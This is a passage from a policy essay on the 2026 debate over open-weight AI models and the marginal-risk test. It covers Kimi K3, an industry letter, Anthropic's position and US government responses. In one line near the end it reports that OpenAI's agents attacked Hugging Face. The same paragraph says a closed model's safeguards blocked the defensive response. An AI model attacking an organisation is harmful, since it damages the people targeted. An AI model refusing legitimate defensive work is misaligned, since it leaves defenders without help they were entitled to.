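The dispute returned in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable models. Its launch revived earlier efforts by some US officials to keep such models out. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have cut off US access without a licence.

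On 24 July, Microsoft and 24 other organisations, including Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, published a letter on open weights and American leadership. Google and OpenAI joined within days, and the letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibition, ask for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", and warn against "premature restrictions".

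The signatories mainly draw comparisons with closed models, which they point out can be breached or misused by attackers and can fail in ways outsiders don't see. They don't compare Kimi K3 with the open models that were already available or estimate how much harm it would add, and the letter doesn't use the term "marginal risk". Yet at least five signatories, Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla, GitHub and Databricks, had used the term in their 2024 comments to NTIA. GitHub and Databricks had also argued against restrictions then, so their position stayed the same even though the letter doesn't use the term.

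A short letter to politicians has no room for a risk assessment, so the missing term is weak evidence of how these companies judge their own releases. The demand for demonstrated harm matters more because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. Under a strict reading, it would allow the release of a model that had helped novices make a virus in a laboratory trial, because nobody would have been hurt yet.

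Outsiders also could not have fully assessed Kimi K3 when the letter came out. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta* reports that the model's weights were due the following Monday, three days after the letter. People could already use Kimi K3 through Moonshot's service, but they couldn't yet fine-tune the weights to find out what an attacker might get from them. The companies took a position on a class of models before outsiders could properly test its newest member.

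### Anthropic's refusal to sign

Anthropic was the only leading AI company to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He also wrote that stopping US businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

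A ban on business use leaves the weights online, so it prevents hardly any attacks, however dangerous the model is. Defenders of open weights reasoned this way in 2024, when CDT asked whether a restriction would relieve the harm. Anthropic and CDT agree on this narrow point, for much the same reason. But Amodei wrote that he had held his views for years, so the agreement doesn't show that the test changed an opponent's mind.

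Unlike the signatories, Amodei would require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Alignment risks are the dangers of a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Less capable models would be exempt. He wrote that whether open models pose an increased risk should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". The signatories also favour rigorous evaluation, but they would let publishing continue unless someone demonstrates harm.

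He didn't say what result should stop a release, which baseline the testers should use, or who loses if the results are inconclusive. Depending on how those questions are answered, the results of the 2025 laboratory trial of novices could justify either release or restriction. He also thought that testing would have to be global to be effective, and suggested that China might cooperate on preventing AI-designed biological weapons because that is in its interest too.

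The disagreement continued in August. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Amodei favoured rules that would leave room for open weights while addressing their specific risks. Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, compared Amodei's approach to a DMV, the US office that issues driving licences. The comparison fits the dispute about the burden of proof fairly well, since drivers have to pass a test before using the road, while publishers can sell a book without one.

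### The government's response

US officials mostly discussed Kimi K3 in terms other than marginal risk. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration backed open-weight models but accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. TechRadar reports that Moonshot denied it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "open source is not open season on American IP".

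Whether Moonshot copied a competitor matters for commercial law and for the race with China, but it doesn't show how much harm the model adds. If Moonshot had developed the same weights by itself, a criminal could do just as much with them.

The administration considered sanctions and trade bans on Chinese open models but held back for now after Silicon Valley objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the *New York Times*. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open-weight models* describes a preference for banning particular models on national-security grounds. Those grounds could include misuse, so some officials may have been considering added risk.

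By early August the White House had a voluntary framework for working with AI developers that left out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that this shifted attention to how the administration would treat Chinese models. NTIA had adopted the marginal-risk test partly to stop the government from treating open models more strictly than closed ones with a similar balance of risks and benefits. The 2026 framework treats open models less strictly than closed ones, though participation is voluntary even for the developers it covers.

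### A claim that the test helps

In 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that the marginal-risk test "helps resolve debate" over the safety of open weights, but they don't name a dispute it resolved. They come from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the developer Z.AI, so their support shows the idea has spread beyond the American researchers who proposed it.

Their own framework gives reasons to doubt that the test settled the dispute. They write that comparing a model with a baseline at release doesn't settle how much harm the model could cause later. DeepSeek-R1, for example, reasoned better than earlier models, which makes misuse more practical if users can get past its refusals. Further training can also weaken its protections. They also expect people with different risk tolerances to reach different conclusions about the same model.

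Tse and colleagues sort models into three release zones rather than relying on comparison alone. Green models may be released in full, yellow ones call for staged or restricted access, and red ones must be delayed. A model enters the red zone by crossing a "red line", a specified unacceptable outcome in a field such as biological threats or cyberattacks. Under that wording, a developer would have to hold back a copy of a dangerous open model even if its marginal risk was close to zero.

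They also choose where to place the burden of proof. They leave loss of control out of their risk analysis because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Someone more worried about takeover could answer that there is no substantial evidence of the opposite either. Their red lines do cover loss of control, so a model could still fail on that ground, but critics have to show that openness adds to the danger before loss of control is included in the comparison.

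### Where the parties stand

The table sets out what each party committed itself to.

| Party | Baseline | Burden of proof | Risk limit | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, 2024 | closed models, other technologies, existing open models | on those who want restrictions | not stated | monitor, and consider intervening if marginal risks substantially outweigh benefits |
| Microsoft and other signatories, 2026 | mainly closed models | on those who want restrictions | not stated | avoid premature restrictions |
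| Anthropic, 2026 | closed models in general, not stated for the tests | developers must undergo tests, rule for unclear results not stated | not stated | no ban on the category, mandatory testing |
| Tse and colleagues, 2026 | existing tools and closed models | developers must assess the worst case, critics must show that openness worsens loss of control | not stated for the total, red lines for each model | full, staged or suspended release, depending on the zone |

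NTIA didn't state a burden of proof, but it wanted "significant evidence of risk" before any restriction on access, which has the same effect. The risk limits column is the most striking because none of the four sets a maximum for total risk, although Tse and colleagues repeat the warning that small increases compound and ask developers to review their thresholds periodically.

In the invented novice case, all four parties could accept that a new model raises the chance of success to 8%, up from 7% with the best existing open model, and still disagree about what to do. NTIA would weigh the extra percentage point against the added benefits. The signatories would want to see actual harm before restricting anything. Anthropic would send the model for testing, but its statement includes no threshold for passing. Tse and colleagues would suspend the release if 8% crossed a red line, and otherwise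 might publish the model in full or in stages.

All four parties agree that evidence should guide policy, and each compares open models with closed ones in some way. This is an improvement on a debate in which one side asked whether a model could describe a pathogen and the other asked whether Wikipedia already did. None of the four proposes banning open weights as a category.

Their reasons for rejecting a ban differ. NTIA thought the evidence was too thin, and the signatories expect openness to make AI safer. Amodei thinks a ban on business use would miss the attackers. Tse and colleagues argue that the most serious risks come from a small number of models near the frontier, so restricting the rest would do little good.

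These reasons would lead to different positions if a large trial showed that an open model doubled novices' success at making a virus. NTIA would lose its main reason for waiting, and Tse and colleagues might place the model in the red zone. The signatories could still say that defenders need the model. Amodei could keep opposing a ban on business use while wanting to stop the next such release. Because one trial could end the agreement, the dispute doesn't meet the criterion for being settled.

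Even people who agree on testing disagree about what should follow. A proposal in Just Security would make market access for every AI model depend on passing safety tests, whatever its country of origin. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also published in Just Security, argues for testing and restricting Chinese models in particular. Test results alone can't settle whether a model's origin should count against it, which is where the two policies differ.

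Most of the disagreement about risk has therefore moved to how much evidence is enough and who has to produce it. The disagreement about Chinese models is now largely about questions the test doesn't address, because an official who knew the exact marginal risk would still have to decide how to respond to copying or to competition from China.

### Other explanations for the agreement

The limited agreement of 2026 might have come about without the test, because models had changed a great deal in two years. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as approaching US frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, which gave American businesses much more to lose from a ban than in 2024. But The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 trailed leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity benchmarks. A company could reasonably have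 seen a large new benefit and a smaller new danger without having read the 2024 paper.

Events may also have persuaded people. After OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, Hugging Face tried to use a closed commercial model in its response, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face then turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, as The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports. This is one case, and a closed developer could solve the problem by giving security teams special access. But it illustrates the signatories' claim that defenders need open models, and is probably more memorable than a table of benchmark scores.

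Commercial interest also explains some of the positions. The Decoder notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models and that many backers of the letter want to curb the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models. That article appeared on 22 July and described a position the two companies shared, but OpenAI signed the letter days later.

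New research on marginal risk is unlikely to explain such a quick change. There may have been no real change, since a company can want more scrutiny of open models and still oppose premature restrictions. Commercial interest doesn't neatly explain every case either. Axios observes that Google and OpenAI depend on the same closed business model as Anthropic, and both signed.

Competition with China gave people another reason to oppose restrictions. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems and cede leadership in open models to other countries. Someone convinced by this argument may oppose a restriction even when the marginal risk is considerable.

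Because all these things changed between 2024 and 2026, the public record can't show how much the test contributed. There was no comparison group of officials and companies who hadn't heard of marginal risk. The people who spoke up in 2026 were often not those who had argued in 2024, and companies' public statements may not include all their reasons. Most of the positions that can be followed across both years didn't change, so there is little convergence to explain.

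The test's influence on technical practice is easier to believe. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing open models before releasing it, and Tse and colleagues ask developers to make such comparisons routinely. Both procedures resemble what Kapoor and colleagues proposed, though a careful company might have thought to make the comparison anyway.

An experiment could isolate the test's effect. Researchers could give two similar panels of officials the same evidence about a proposed release, and have one panel work through the test's six steps while the other deliberated as it liked. Each official would then estimate the added risk, recommend release or restriction, and give reasons. If the panel using the test agreed more closely than the other panel about the added risk, but no more closely about whether to release the model, the test would have moved the dispute without settling it.
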